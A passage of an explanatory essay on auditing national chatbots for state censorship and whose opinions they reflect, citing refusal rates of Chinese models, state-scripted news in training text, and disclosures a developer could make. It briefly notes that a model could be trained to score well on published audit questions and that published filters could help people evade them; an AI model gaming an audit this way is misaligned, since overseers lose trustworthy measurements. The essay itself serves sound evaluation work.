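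That pattern is a correlation, but the researchers also tested a possible mechanism. In a large open collection of Chinese training text, 1.64 percent of documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. A developer who adds text in the national language to represent a country's people may therefore also be adding news that its government scripted or selected.

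In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the models from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country affected refusals much more than the language did.

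This doesn't contradict Amayuelas and colleagues, because they measured how models write about topics that most of them will discuss, while Pan and Xu chose subjects that Chinese censors are known to suppress. An auditor who measured only refusals or only slant would miss the other. How the auditor records missing answers also matters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent DeepSeek-R1 646 sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones for comparison. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", and an auditor who discarded errors as technical faults would lose those cases.

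Refusal rates are a poor test of whose values a model reflects on minority topics. Pan and Xu classed subjects such as ethnic minorities as less sensitive, because the government allows discussion of them as long as it follows the official view. The Chinese models refused questions on these subjects much less often than more sensitive ones. A Uyghur user who asks about her own people may therefore get an answer, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether that answer merely repeats the official view. None of these audits asked questions in Uyghur or Tibetan.

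### Who runs the audit

| Auditor | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The model, training data, raters' records, filters and users' conversations | Questions its staff don't think of, and results it prefers not to publish |
| A state-approved laboratory | The model and any documents the state demands | Groups and opinions that the official values leave out |
| An outside researcher | The public service, or the full model if it is open | Training data, hidden instructions and filters |
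| The affected group | The public service, and its own language and customs | Causes inside the model, effects on other groups and dissent within its own |

The provider has by far the best access to the model, but also the most to lose from a bad result. In China, providers write the test questions for their own models. Outside researchers are freer to publish, and they uncovered most of what is known about caste bias in chatbots, but they often have to guess at causes. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found that both a model's region of origin and the language of the prompt affect its answers. The region also influences the choice of training data, languages and moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate these effects.

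Researchers may not be testing what users see, because they usually send questions through a programming interface, while most people use an app. Pan and Xu's automated test recorded only individual answers, but when they tried the services by hand, they found that a provider could also delete a whole conversation.

An affected group can recognize mistakes that outsiders would miss. An Ede speaker would notice that advice to rely on the eldest son is wrong for her family, while a laboratory in Hanoi might mark it correct. But she can't tell whether the cause is the training text, the raters or a filter. The auditors could divide the work, with the group writing the questions, the provider running them on the version people use, and a researcher checking the calculations. This would also fit the EU's rule on sensitive data, because the provider could publish group totals without handing over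 anyone's ethnicity.

A state laboratory can have excellent access to a model, as the Ivannikov Institute would under Russia's draft rules, and still not determine whose opinions the model reflects. Suppose that, under official doctrine, a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city. In the invented country with ten million adults, a model that always gives this answer would score 100 percent on a test of the doctrine. It would agree with 80 percent of the citizens who speak only the minority language and 30 percent of the city citizens who speak the official language. If the two groups swapped opinions, the model would still score 100 percent. Outside evaluators who follow China's national standard don't measure opinion either.

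### What a developer would have to disclose

An outsider can measure a model's answers without the developer's help, but can't check a claim the developer never made, so a full audit would require several disclosures from the developer.

- The reference population it claims, including age, residence, citizenship and date.
- The source of any human answers it used, with the number of people in each group, the languages they could answer in and the weights.
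- How it recruited raters and experts, and which groups they belong to.
- The main sources of training text for each language, by country where possible.
- The standing instructions and filters in the local version, and any changes a government asked for.
- A version number, and access for auditors to the same version that users get.
- Its own test results for each group and language, including refusals.

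Some of this information would be sensitive. Publishing filters in full could help people evade them, and a breakdown of raters by religion could expose individuals if only a few belong to one faith. The developer could instead describe the categories that a filter blocks and combine very small groups of raters.

Pan and Xu published all 145 of their test questions, so anyone can repeat the audit, but a developer could also train a model to do well on them. Auditors could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next round.

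The published documents that come closest each cover part of the list.

| Document | What an auditor can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's localization policy and Model Spec | Rules on what a local version may change | The people whose norms it should follow |
| NVIDIA's documentation of its Indian personas | The census, its date and the main simplifications | Caste and tribe, and religion in the public files |
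| The KorNAT paper | Respondents' backgrounds and weights | Foreign residents |
| The Community Alignment paper | Targets for raters, and the groups it failed to recruit | People who don't use AI |
| The *Collective Constitutional AI* paper | The population, recruitment, votes and resulting principles | Balance by race, and a product in public use |

*Collective Constitutional AI* comes closest to full disclosure, because Anthropic and its partner named a population, explained how they recruited from it and compared the resulting model with public opinion. That model was an experiment, however. Among released national models, Apertus is probably the easiest to audit, because its developers published the charter they trained it on and surveyed Swiss residents about the charter.

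Amayuelas and colleagues argue that those who deploy a model across languages, not just those who train it, have a duty to disclose how its answers differ. For a national chatbot, the deployer could be a ministry. The ministry may not know what the developer did, but it can use the contract to require the developer to say whom the model is meant to represent.
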